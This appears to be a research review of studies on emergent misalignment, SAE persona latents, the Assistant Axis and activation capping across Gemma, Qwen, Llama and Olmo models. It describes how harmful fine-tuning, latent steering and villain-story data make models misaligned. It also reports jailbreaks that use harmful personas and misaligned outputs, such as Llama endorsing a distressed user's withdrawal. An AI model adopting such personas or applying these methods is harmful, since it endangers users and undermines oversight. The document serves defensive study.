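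Li and colleagues also found that some directions do not converge. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from bad medical and risky financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions averaged −0.04. Differences in format seem to explain much of this gap. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the medical direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the direction from the same medical content rewritten as code.

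Two such directions can share a persona feature even if their cosine is low. Suppose medical training moves a model by (1, 3, 0) and insecure code moves it by (1, 0, 3), where the coordinates are a villain feature, an advice feature and a code feature. The villain feature increases equally in both cases, yet the cosine is 1/10. The low cosine could therefore be consistent with the finding in GPT-4o that latent #10 rose after both kinds of training.

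However, the example can't explain Li and colleagues' ablation result. Their Olmo model trained on medical data gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Comparisons between model families therefore need to use the same harmful dataset in the same format, or a difference between datasets could be mistaken for a difference between families.

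Li and colleagues go further and dispute the persona explanation itself. They measured the distance between each test prompt and the training data in the original model's activations, and found that fine-tuned models answer less maliciously as this distance grows. Across four models trained on insecure code, the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.75. When they instructed the original models to act evil, the correlation averaged only −0.08. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona.

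The second average covers values from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma, so an Olmo model that merely follows an instruction to be evil shows about the same pattern as a fine-tuned one. The result counts against a villain persona that is equally active on every prompt, but a persona feature that responds more strongly when a prompt resembles the training data would produce the same decline with distance.

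## Safety features suppressed by harmful fine-tuning in four open-weight models

Harmful fine-tuning of GPT-4o weakened a group of latents for advice and explanation, and strengthening them again realigned the model. Vetter and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. These models represent three families, since Google develops both Gemma models. Whether the families share a safety persona depends partly on whether the same features weaken in each and whether restoring them has the same effect.

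### One procedure for four models

Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on sound answers and another on harmful ones in each of three domains: medicine, law and security. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the data for an earlier study, which filtered out openly harmful answers, so the bad advice is subtle. Each copy was trained for one pass over 5,400 examples, using LoRA adapters on a model with weights compressed to 4 bits. None of the copies trained on sound answers had a misalignment rate above 0.42%, or one answer in 240.

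The search for features then had four steps:

1. Compare the two copies' latents on the same 44 prompts, with the sound copy as the reference.
2. Keep the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most.
3. Read the descriptions of these latents, most of them written by GPT-5, and pick promising ones by hand.
4. Steer with each chosen latent at several strengths, and look for the largest effect that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

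The strengths themselves can't be compared between models. Vetter and colleagues tried values from 2 to 4 in Llama and from 4,500 to 7,000 in Gemma 3. Most of this gap probably comes from the length of the residual stream vectors, which differs greatly between models. The relative scale that Wang and colleagues used for GPT-4o avoids the problem.

GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. Its instructions begin with a concern that the model under test might be harmful to humans and end with a plea not to miss any harmful case. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that leading phrases of this kind may bias a judge. They also rescored a fixed set of answers, some from an earlier study led by Kaczér, using different judges and different rules for borderline scores. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Newer judges are not obviously much better. Li and colleagues found a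 rank correlation of 0.60 between GPT-5.4's scores and human scores on 200 answers.

A difference of a few percentage points between two of Vetter and colleagues' rates is therefore weak evidence of a real effect, especially because all 240 answers respond to the same eight questions. Large differences are more reliable, because the same judge scored both sets of answers in each comparison.

Every fine-tuning run also used the same random seed, perhaps partly because testing was slow. Testing one latent at one strength took 40 to 90 minutes in the smaller models and three to five hours in Gemma 3. Arditi and Chen's check with three seeds suggests that the rankings for Llama and Qwen would mostly stay the same in a new run, but it did not include a Gemma model.

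### What rises and what falls

Latents for role-play, jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation become more active in all four models. Latents for empathy, responses to people in crisis, refusal and assistant identity become less active.

The suppressed features look more like a safety-oriented persona than the GPT-4o features do, since none of the ten GPT-4o labels mentioned refusal. They still only partly match Yang and colleagues' definition, because empathy and assistant identity fit a friendly adviser who is not particularly cautious just as well.

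The agreement also concerns broad categories, not individual latents. Vetter and colleagues took these categories from earlier papers, including Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-4o. They acknowledge that selecting latents by hand is subjective and may miss some whose descriptions don't sound relevant. In a stricter version, the person sorting the descriptions would not know whether each latent had risen or fallen.

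Individual latents respond less consistently to the three harmful datasets than the categories suggest. In Gemma 3, a latent for arguments in favour of lethal force ranks 200th among the latents that rise after harmful legal training and 4,063rd after medical training, but falls after security training. A latent for infidelity rises after medical and security training but falls slightly after legal training. A latent can therefore count as amplified in a model even though training on one of the datasets weakened it.

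The logit lens offers a partial check on the latents' descriptions. For Gemma 3's "harmful jailbreak persona" latent, the closest tokens include "immoral", "sinister" and "sadistic", which fit the label. For Llama's latent for DAN, a well-known jailbreak character that ignores all rules, they include "uint", "likes" and "Libraries", which have no clear connection to the label. The Llama label could still be right, because a latent in the middle of a network can act through later layers without favouring any particular word, but the evidence for it comes from steering and the text that activates the latent.

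The study also isn't a fully independent replication for Llama and Qwen, because Vetter and colleagues reused Arditi and Chen's SAEs. The DAN latent, number 87027, is the same evil jailbreak character that Arditi and Chen found in Llama. The three other Llama latents that Vetter and colleagues highlight, for abusive control, grandiose praise and crude parody, also resemble latents on Arditi and Chen's list. A flaw in the Llama SAE would affect both studies. The two Gemma models are a better test of whether the pattern recurs, since their SAEs come from Google's separate Gemma Scope project.

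Arditi and Chen's list for Qwen contained no jailbreak latents, but in the reuse Vetter and colleagues found two Qwen latents that fire on jailbreak prompts, including one for "AIM", an amoral character that users ask chatbots to play. The apparent difference between the families therefore seems to have come from which latents were chosen.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) also provides some evidence of suppression, without using SAEs. It tracks individual neurons associated with safety in five code-writing models. After 600 updates of harmful fine-tuning, many of these neurons had become less active, and the models complied with more harmful requests. Because neurons can be measured without a learned dictionary, this result doesn't depend on how an SAE divides up the activations, though it does depend on how the researchers decided which neurons to associate with safety.

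### Steering aligned models towards misalignment

Vetter and colleagues added the amplified latents to aligned models to find out which ones influence behaviour. The table shows the strongest latent in each model beside the highest misalignment rate that harmful fine-tuning produced in any of the three domains.

| Model | Strongest latent | Misalignment from steering | Incoherent answers | Misalignment from fine-tuning |
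|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.08% | 9.58% | 35.00% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.00% | 10.00% | 27.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.58% | 2.50% | 27.08% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.25% | 9.58% | 26.67% |

In both Gemma models, steering with a single latent caused more misalignment than fine-tuning did. It caused clearly less in Qwen and slightly less in Llama. The Llama figure may be too low. Its best latent produced 24.58% misalignment at the highest strength tested, with few incoherent answers, so stronger steering might have produced more.

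For Gemma 2, the appendix also lists 35.88% for a latent that fires on megalomaniac declarations. Neither this rate nor the latent's incoherence rate of 3.53% is possible with 240 answers, but both are possible with 170. The difference from 35.00% is too small to matter in itself, but the higher figure would make this latent Gemma 2's strongest, instead of the one associated with moralizing and strong views about gender roles.

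The strongest latents in the four models have only their unpleasantness in common. Gemma 3's strongest latent represents a character that jailbreakers request by name, and Qwen's represents the view that the end justifies the means. Llama's activates on extravagant praise and self-awarded titles. In Gemma 2, a latent for urgent political appeals to a collective "we" also produced 31.25% misalignment, though its description contains nothing malicious.

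The size of a latent's shift poorly predicted its effect. Gemma 2's latent for sarcastic praise ranked fourth or fifth by shift in every domain, but steering with it produced 10.42% misalignment. The latent for megalomaniac declarations had over three times that effect and ranked between 74th and 330th. Qwen's strongest latent made the top 200 only after legal training and ranked 1,430th after security training. A cutoff at 200 could therefore exclude latents with large effects, both among those that rise and among those that fall.

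Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, select latents by how much they contribute to a misaligned answer instead of ranking them by how much they shift during fine-tuning. A latent that strongly affects the output would then still reach the steering stage even if it barely changed.

Vetter and colleagues also steered with randomly chosen latents as a baseline. They conclude that few latents can cause misalignment and that the effect depends on the choice of latent. This rules out the simplest objection, that any sufficiently strong disturbance makes a model say bad things.

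A random latent is a weak control, however, as *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows. Its experiments steer a Llama model and a Qwen model with a direction for a particular task and with other directions of equal length. In Llama, the task's own direction had a normalised effect of 0.82, and no other direction exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, the task's own direction scored 0.54 and a random direction scored 0.18, but three directions with structure different from the target task's scored between 0.61 and 0.67. A researcher who used only the random direction for comparison would have wrongly concluded that the effect in Qwen was specific to the task.

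Matching the length of the directions may not be enough either, because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model's general behaviour by very different amounts. *SteerCheck* (2026) instead matches controls by how far they shift the model's output probabilities on material unrelated to the target behaviour. A DeepSeek model passed its test on open-ended answers, but a Qwen model did not. The test involved different steering vectors from Vetter and colleagues', but the result is a reason to use stronger controls for Qwen in particular.

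### Strengthening the suppressed latents

The most direct evidence on safety features comes from the reverse test, in which Vetter and colleagues took the copies trained on harmful medical advice and strengthened a latent that this kind of training suppresses. If the latent weakened alongside the model's good behaviour but did not contribute to it, strengthening it should change little.

The misalignment rate dropped close to zero in Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2. For comparison, the table gives the best result from subtracting one of the amplified latents.

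| Model | Harmful medical copy | One amplified latent subtracted | One suppressed latent strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.92% | 2.92% | 1.67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.74% | 3.75% | 2.50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.50% | 0.42% | 1.25% |

In Llama, misaligned answers fell from 55 out of 240 to 4, and in Gemma 2 they fell from 66 to 3. Vetter and colleagues report the best of several latents and strengths, which makes the effect look slightly larger than it is, but luck in the selection could not produce drops of this size. The starting rate for Qwen is less certain because another table in the paper gives 25.42% for the same copy, but the drop is large from either starting rate. The two interventions also work about equally well, since the last two columns differ by at most three answers in any row.

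The three suppressed latents have quite different descriptions: one concerns claims about the assistant's role, another warnings about consent, and the third polite uncertainty. The causal results are therefore similar across the models, at least on this measure, but what the latents seem to represent does not match closely.

All three latents may belong to the same cautious character, since a careful assistant says what it is, asks about consent and admits doubt. Each model's SAE might have divided this character into latents differently, and the researchers might have picked out a different part of it in each model. If so, strengthening one part could restore the others. A researcher could test this by strengthening the polite uncertainty latent and measuring whether that model's refusal and consent latents also become more active in later layers.

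But the results would look the same if the latents had little in common except that each one steers the model away from villainous answers. This is a serious possibility, because the re-aligning latents that OpenAI found in GPT-4o include one for sad news and one for legal and financial documents. A latent's ability to re-align a model is therefore weak evidence that it represents caution.

OpenAI also speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona involves suppressing its default one. If so, activations of the assistant and empathy latents would fall whether or not the new persona was harmful. One way to test this would be to fine-tune the four models to talk like pirates while still giving sound advice. If activations of the refusal and consent latents fell as far as they do after harmful training, the drop would not be specific to safety.

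A latent could reduce the misalignment rate by making the model decline or hedge on everything, without improving its judgement. Vetter and colleagues' judge can label an answer a refusal instead of scoring its alignment, and an answer that evades the question has little harmful content to penalise. This concern applies especially to a latent described as polite uncertainty. The paper includes a separate judge prompt that rates how directly an answer addresses the question, from 0 for a complete refusal to 100 for a direct answer. A persona would be a better explanation than general evasiveness if the steered model still scored high on this scale for harmless questions and low mainly for harmful ones.

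Stronger controls would help here too, because the paper's re-alignment tables for amplified latents include only the selected latents and the unsteered model, with no random latents. The most useful control would be to amplify structured but irrelevant latents, such as one for recipes or one for business letters, in the same misaligned copies. If this also brought Qwen down to 2.50%, the consent and uncertainty labels would not explain the drop.

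In the appendix's re-alignment tests on Gemma 3, subtracting the most effective amplified latent for each copy lowered misalignment from 35.00% to 4.17% in the medical copy, from 25.42% to 8.75% in the legal copy and from 27.08% to 6.25% in the security copy. The most effective latent for the medical and legal copies activates on descriptions of artificial intelligence and dystopian science fiction. Yet adding it to an aligned Gemma 3 produced only 4.38% misalignment, the lowest rate of the nine latents listed. The jailbreak persona latent produced 62.08% misalignment when added, but subtracting it lowered the legal copy's rate only to 16.25%.

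A latent's ability to cause misalignment therefore does not always match its ability to reverse it. OpenAI had found this for the protective latents in GPT-4o, and it can also happen with amplified latents, as in Gemma 3. So a latent that repairs a misaligned model is not necessarily one whose loss made the model misaligned.

The tables also seem to contain a copying error. Llama's parody latent and Gemma 2's latent for clandestine operations have the same six re-alignment figures to two decimal places. At least one row is probably wrong, though neither latent is the best in its model.

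Safe behaviour doesn't seem to require every suppressed feature to return to normal. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, a defence called SAFEHOLD trains the code models towards safe outputs during harmful fine-tuning. Harmful compliance dropped substantially and many of the weakened neurons became active again, but some did not. Refusal apparently doesn't depend on one fixed set of neurons, so a monitor's low reading on one suppressed latent need not mean that the model is dangerous.

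### Tracing the features to web text

Where do the persona features come from? Vetter and colleagues ran the models over one million documents of the kind used in pretraining and recorded which ones activated 23 of the misalignment-causing latents most. The score of a document for a given latent is the latent's mean activation over all T tokens:

score = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_T) / T

Ranking documents by mean activation favours those that are relevant throughout, whereas ranking by maximum activation would favour those with a single strongly activating word. Mean activation drops by a factor of 3 to 15 between the top 1,000 documents and the top 30,000, so for most purposes only the top of the ranking matters.

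The top documents fall into three recurring groups:

- Stories and role-play about dark characters, manipulation and domination. Gemma 3's jailbreak persona latent has the clearest villain profile.
- Accounts of coercive control, including first-person reports of abuse and stories of vigilantes who present harm as self-defence.
- Writing that shares a tone more than a subject. Sarcasm latents fire on mockery and irony about all sorts of topics, and jailbreak latents fire on text about getting round restrictions.

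For some latents in the third group, no single topic makes up more than 10% of the top documents. This suggests that they detect more than topics, though a manner of speaking is only part of a character. The top documents for the villain and domination latents are concentrated in fewer topics, so those latents may only be detecting topics.

As a check, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 top documents for each of its latents. The latent's activation rose in 21 of 23 cases, and in 8 of them it reached the top 200. The documents can therefore strengthen the feature, but the model may not have first learned it from them. The collection comes from Dolma 3, a public corpus assembled for the Olmo 3 models, not from the training data of Llama, Qwen or Gemma. Showing that certain documents create a persona feature would require pretraining a model without them.

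The analysis also traces only latents that can cause misalignment. It does not show which documents the latents for refusal, consent or uncertainty come from, and these latents matter most for a safety persona.

### Villain stories as training data

Training on stories about villains might make a model misaligned if those stories activate the villain features. Vetter and colleagues tested this with the top 50,000 documents for one latent in each of Gemma 3, Gemma 2 and Llama. They filtered the documents for quality and had a language model write a question that each one could answer. GPT-4o-mini then prepared two versions of the data. In the first, it removed menus, adverts and other web page clutter but kept the content, tone and meaning. In the second, it used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer.

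Fine-tuning on the cleaned-up human text caused little misalignment. The highest rate was 4.58%, in a run where about a third of the answers were incoherent. Lower learning rates kept some models coherent but left them aligned, while higher ones mostly made them ramble. Uncleaned documents were even less effective, and models trained on them often produced something like a web page instead of an answer.

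The newly written pairs did produce misalignment in both Gemma models, up to 10.42% in Gemma 3, where 9.58% of answers were incoherent. So the subject matter of the documents can misalign a model, but only in a suitable form. Vetter and colleagues can't yet say whether this depends on the question-and-answer format or on some property of model-written text. Li and colleagues found that changing only the format of a harmful dataset, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

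Vetter and colleagues made further pairs from randomly chosen documents to separate the effect of content from that of form. At the highest learning rate, the random documents produced 3.96% misalignment in Gemma 3, compared with 10.42% for the villain documents. In Gemma 2, the rates were 3.75% and 6.25%. Over both models, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times as high with the villain documents. They conclude that content accounts for most of the effect. That holds for Gemma 3 at this learning rate, but in Gemma 2 the random documents produced more than half as much misalignment as the villain documents.

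Even harmless but odd data can produce misalignment rates in this range. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences and found that 5.88% of its coherent answers were misaligned. Their scoring method differs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can reach rates of 5 or 6% without adopting a villain persona.

In the last experiment, Vetter and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on pairs based on documents that activate Gemma 3's jailbreak persona latent, and Gemma 3 on pairs based on documents that activate Gemma 2's latent for collective political appeals. The table gives misalignment rates at the two higher learning rates.

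| Model trained | Source of the pairs | Rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Rate at 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Own latent (political appeals) | 7.08% | 6.25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3's latent (jailbreak persona) | 10.83% | 8.33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Own latent (jailbreak persona) | 7.08% | 10.42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 2's latent (political appeals) | 3.30% | 5.83% |

The pairs based on the jailbreak persona caused more misalignment in both models, whichever model had supplied the latent. Data chosen with a model's own latent was therefore not especially effective at misaligning that model. The simplest explanation is that training on stories of evil characters causes more misalignment than training on political appeals, and that both models respond to these stories similarly.

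The paper describes this as transfer across model families. Under the definition used in this report, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 belong to one family, so the result shows transfer between two generations of Google's models. The agreement is also only behavioural. The experiment did not move either latent into the other model, and it would have given the same result if each model had represented its villain in a completely different form.

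## The default Assistant persona in Gemma, Qwen and Llama

Harmful fine-tuning weakens latents for assistant identity in GPT-4o and in the four open-weight models that Vetter and colleagues studied. A shared safety persona might therefore be the Assistant, the helpful character that chat models play by default. Google, Alibaba and Meta, which develop Gemma, Qwen and Llama, all train towards much the same character, so their models could plausibly represent it similarly. But a model can be polite, organised and eager to help without being cautious, so evidence that several families share an Assistant persona does not establish that they share a safety persona.

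### Role vectors and principal components

Lu and colleagues looked for the Assistant persona in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of their 275 roles, they wrote five system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) with Claude Sonnet 4's help. Each model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model classified each answer by whether the model being tested fully played the role, mixed it with an AI identity, or did not play it.

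A role vector is the average of the middle layer's residual stream over all the tokens of a role's answers. Full and partial performances gave separate vectors, so each model has between 377 and 463 role vectors. A trait vector is the difference between the means for opposite instructions, such as one to be calm and one to avoid calmness. A role vector is a plain average, so it also contains whatever all the answers have in common. Lu and colleagues therefore subtract the average role vector r̄ from each role vector rᵢ before comparing them.

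They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component, PC1, is the vector p of length one that maximises

Σᵢ (p · (rᵢ − r̄))²

Each later component does the same among the directions at right angles to the earlier ones. An example with invented numbers shows what PC1 can miss. Suppose four roles have these positions after the subtraction, where the first coordinate is resemblance to the Assistant and the second is kindness:

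| Role | Resemblance to the Assistant | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant | 4 | 1 |
| Reviewer | 4 | −1 |
| Angel | −4 | 2 |
| Demon | −4 | −2 |

The squared values in the first column add up to 64 and those in the second to 10, and the two columns are uncorrelated. PC1 is therefore (1, 0) and accounts for 64/74, or 86%, of the variation. It separates consultants from demons very well but gives the angel and the demon the same value.

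Real models need more dimensions than this. Lu and colleagues needed 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama to account for 70% of the variation between roles.

### How closely the three models agree

In all three models, one end of PC1 has roles such as evaluator, analyst and consultant, and the other has roles such as bard, trickster and ghost. The roles' alignments with PC1 correlate above 0.92 for every pair of models. The three models are less alike on later components. On PC2, the correlation is 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. On PC3, it is 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's component has almost nothing in common with theirs.

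The default Assistant lies near one end of that dimension, PC1. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the average default answer is within 0.03 of an end. On the other nine of the top ten components, it is 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearest end. Lu and colleagues computed the components from the role vectors alone and placed the default answers on them afterward, so the method did not force the Assistant to an end.

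They define the Assistant Axis itself more directly, as a contrast vector:

a = (mean activation of default answers) − (mean of the fully role-playing vectors)

The axis's cosine similarity with PC1 is above 0.60 at every layer of the three models and above 0.71 at the middle layer. The two directions are similar but not interchangeable, because at a cosine of 0.71, an angle of about 45 degrees, up to half of the axis's squared length could lie outside PC1.

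Subtracting one average from another always gives some direction, so a contrast vector can be computed in any model. Finding an Assistant Axis in all three families is therefore weak evidence that they agree. The correlations on PC1 and the effects of steering are stronger evidence.

In Llama 3.1 70B, PC1 did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the others, and the default answers did not lie at one end. Lu and colleagues therefore warn that PC1 need not be an Assistant axis in every model, and they recommend the contrast vector. The correlations above 0.92 would probably have been lower if the study had used Llama 3.1 70B instead of Llama 3.3 70B, which is the same size and from the same family, so three models are too few to establish a general rule.

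It is also unclear how much of the agreement comes from chat training. Lu and colleagues ran answers written by the chat version of Gemma 2 27B through the base version. The two versions' vectors for the same role had a cosine similarity above 0.99, and their first components had a similarity of 0.93. They conclude that the main dimensions of character probably already exist after pretraining.

The same result suggests that role vectors depend heavily on the text, regardless of which version of the model wrote it. A model playing a bard writes in verse and one playing a reviewer writes assessments, so the three families could agree on PC1 partly because their models write similar text for the same role. One could test this by having every role answer in the same plain style and checking whether the correlation remains.

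To see what the axis represents before chat training, Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B by adding the axis from their chat versions, then had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions shifted towards supportive and professional roles such as therapist and consultant, and mentioned religious purposes less often. Anthropic's summary of the work also links the axis to helpful professionals. The similarity between families may therefore come mostly from how people write about such professionals, and safety training may add to it later.

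Lu and colleagues did not transfer one model's axis to another, so these results do not show that the models represent the persona in the same way. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) describes a method that could test this, which places directions from different models in a shared coordinate system built from fixed reference points called anchors. It reports that behavioural directions from several families align in this system, and that directions reconstructed from it can steer models for which the method used no labelled examples of the behaviour. A similar test for the Assistant Axis would reconstruct Qwen's axis from those of Gemma and Llama and check whether the reconstructed axis also makes Qwen's answers less harmful.

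### Steering and activation capping

Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to stop identifying as an AI, but the characters that replaced the Assistant differed by model. Lu and colleagues tested this with 50 roles, such as debugger and economist, that a model normally plays while still calling itself an AI. When steered, Qwen tended to invent a human life, including, in one answer, a birth in São Paulo. Gemma more often adopted nonhuman characters, while Llama adopted human and nonhuman ones about equally often.

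The test more relevant to safety used 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the jailbreaks produced harmful answers, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the harmful questions were asked alone. Steering the models towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers.

Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. The steered models usually still answered the question, but harmlessly. When Llama was playing an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, it suggested destroying equipment. With steering, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. This is safer, but it is closer to how a sensible adviser behaves than to the refusals in Yang and colleagues' definition of a safety persona.

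Constant steering also pushes on answers that don't need it. Lu and colleagues therefore tested activation capping, which changes an activation only when its value along the axis is too low:

h′ = h − min(v·h − τ, 0)v

Here v is the axis scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest value an activation may have along it. If τ is 4, a value of 1 is raised to 4, while a value of 6 stays the same.

The paper reports capping results for Qwen and Llama at several thresholds and ranges of layers, but none for Gemma. The best settings applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the later half of each network. Harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly improved a few scores. The threshold was close to the average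 value for default Assistant answers, so the cap probably changed many ordinary answers too, which makes the steady benchmark scores more informative.

After a 60% reduction from the rates above, at least a quarter of the jailbreaks would still succeed. Lu and colleagues chose the settings based on results from these same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the trade-off could be somewhat worse on new ones. Capping along PC1 instead of the contrast vector prevented fewer harmful answers in both models, which is another reason not to treat the two as the same direction.

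### Drift without a jailbreak

A model can also move away from the Assistant in an ordinary conversation. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code, but moved towards the other end in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Gemma also moved somewhat during writing tasks, probably because users asked it for particular creative voices.

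The user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis fairly well, but how far that position moved from the previous turn was hard to predict. How-to questions and requests for technical explanations moved the model back toward the Assistant's range. In one example, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of inside information, and Qwen answered several unethical questions in that role. After it explained things to the user for some turns, its position returned to the Assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful question in half the samples.

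Some of these conversations show that the Assistant end involves more than politeness. One simulated user grew more isolated and eventually spoke of leaving the world behind, and Llama, which had drifted by then, endorsed the idea. In a replay with capping, Llama treated the messages as signs of serious distress and encouraged contact with other people. This response requires some vigilance, because the user had made no harmful request for the model to refuse. It is a single case, however, and Lu and colleagues don't claim that the capped answers were the best possible.

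### Assistant latents in roleplay and stories

An axis measures how Assistant-like a model is with a single number, and says little about what the character consists of. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used SAEs to break it into parts in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a much smaller model. They compared three settings:

- **Assistant.** The model replies in its default character to a user who expresses an emotion.
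- **Roleplay.** The model replies as Jamy, a janitor at a CD store, as Jane, an English teacher, as a factory robot or as a dog named Poppy.
- **Story.** The model writes a story in which a character expresses an emotion.

The dataset has 42,500 samples and covers 25 emotions. The researchers recorded latents at layers 9, 17 and 22 of the model's 34 layers, both on the tokens between the user's message and the model's answer and on the words "you" and "I". They found 11,755 active latents at layer 9, 31,357 at layer 17 and 26,364 at layer 22.

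Several filters then reduced these numbers. A latent had to be active in at least 40% of the samples, or 60% for the pronouns. It also had to be more active in some settings than in others. Latents between the turns had to survive a rewording of the prompt as well. Finally, steering with the latent had to have a consistent effect on the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. This left 108 latents at layer 9, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22.

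Nearly half of the remaining latents make the text more literary, change its tone or introduce a theme such as teaching or machinery. Most of the others affect paragraphing, punctuation or grammar, or have effects too weak or varied to classify, and only 15 bring out the Assistant persona.

| Effect of steering with the latent | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Assistant appears and comments on the task | 4 | 0 | 0 |
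| The speaker adopts the Assistant's habits | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| The speaker takes on an AI's identity | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **8** | **5** | **2** |

The habits include offering help, reassuring the user and asking whether there are any questions. The identity latents become more specific with depth, from being artificial at layer 9 to being Gemma, Google's language model, at layer 22. As a control, Danilov and colleagues also steered with 50 random directions per layer, and none elicited the Assistant persona.

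The roleplay personas keep much of this Assistant core. On average, the latents for the Assistant's habits were active in 81.8% of Assistant samples and 56.6% of Roleplay samples. One of these latents, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every persona, including the dog. The latents for habits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of Story samples, with one exception at layer 9. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a roleplay persona is the Assistant with additions, whereas a story character lacks the Assistant's core.

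One of the filters may exaggerate this contrast. To find latents that differ between settings, the researchers used normalised entropy to measure how evenly each latent was active across six categories (the Assistant, the four personas and Story). A perfectly even spread scores 1, and they removed latents above 0.95. A latent equally active in all six categories scores 1 and is removed, while one equally active in the first five and silent in Story scores log 5 / log 6, or about 0.90, and stays. The filter would therefore have removed any part of the Assistant shared equally with the four personas and story characters before the comparison was made.

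The settings also differ in that the Assistant and the personas all reply to a user who has just expressed a feeling, while a story character doesn't. A latent for comforting the user would therefore rarely fire in a story, whoever the character was. This explains less about the identity latents. The latent for Gemma as Google's model fired in 11% to 67.7% of samples for the personas, even though none of them is supposed to be Gemma. A fairer comparison would ask for a story in which Jane the teacher replies to the same emotional message.

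Neither objection affects the finding that personas keep many of the Assistant's latents. This matters for safety because a model playing another persona may keep whatever caution the Assistant has. But none of the 15 latents concerns refusal or danger. The dataset contains little for the model to refuse, and the evenness filter could have removed a caution latent that was active in every setting, so we can't tell from this study whether the core includes one.

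### Immersive simulation mode in Gemma and Llama

Danilov and colleagues also found two latents at layer 9 that separate speaking as a character from speaking about one. They call the associated state "immersive simulation mode". Strengthening either latent makes the text more vivid and theatrical, while suppressing them makes the model sound like an Assistant trying to play a part.

One of the two latents fires in 4.3% of Assistant samples and in all samples where the user asks for a story. It also fires in at least 97.5% of samples for every persona except Jane, the one most like the Assistant in tone and themes, where it fires in 45%. In the Assistant setting, the latent fires most often when the user expresses stress (23%) or anger (16.2%), and the model may then start using stage directions without being asked to act.

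The researchers repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using SAEs that another group trained. They found nine latents for the Assistant's habits and identity. On average, these were active in 74.2% of Assistant samples and 56.4% of Roleplay samples, but almost never in Story samples. Llama also has a latent for immersive mode, which is active in nearly all Roleplay and Story samples and in no Assistant samples.

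The descriptive results agree well between the two families, and the latents also have similar effects when strengthened or suppressed. However, both sets of results came from the same filters and human judgements, so the evenness filter would favour the same contrast with Story in Llama. Danilov and colleagues also did not map Gemma's latents onto Llama's.

Gemma and Llama enter immersive mode differently. The researchers continued 12 emotional and 12 neutral prompts for ten turns, with another language model playing the user. On the emotional prompts, Gemma's latent was strongly active from the first turn and averaged 72% of its usual roleplay level over the whole conversation. Llama's latent started at zero, reached the roleplay level by the fourth turn and stayed there. Neither latent was noticeably active on the neutral prompts.

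The choice of prompts explains part of Gemma's fast start. The researchers picked emotional prompts that already activated immersive mode in a single turn, and they must have relied on Gemma to do so, because Llama's latent never fired in a single turn of the Assistant setting. The full dataset still supports a real difference, since Gemma's latent fired in 4.3% of all single-turn Assistant samples and Llama's in none. A monitor that checks only the first answer could therefore detect the change in Gemma and miss it in Llama.

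On three of the emotional prompts, Llama kept repeating safety refusals in the immersive conversations. The researchers suggest that other mechanisms, possibly including refusal, can override or mask immersive mode. If so, a model can drop its usual Assistant manner and still respond cautiously.

### Does "Assistant-like" mean "safe"?

Lu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the average default answer and each trait vector, which gives a first indication of the Assistant's traits. The table lists the five most and five least similar traits in each model.

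| Model | Most similar to the Assistant | Least similar to the Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious | Poetic, petty, zealous, romantic, disorganized |
| Qwen 3 32B | Pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous | Flippant, impulsive, nonchalant, irreverent, goofy |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive | Edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic, flippant |

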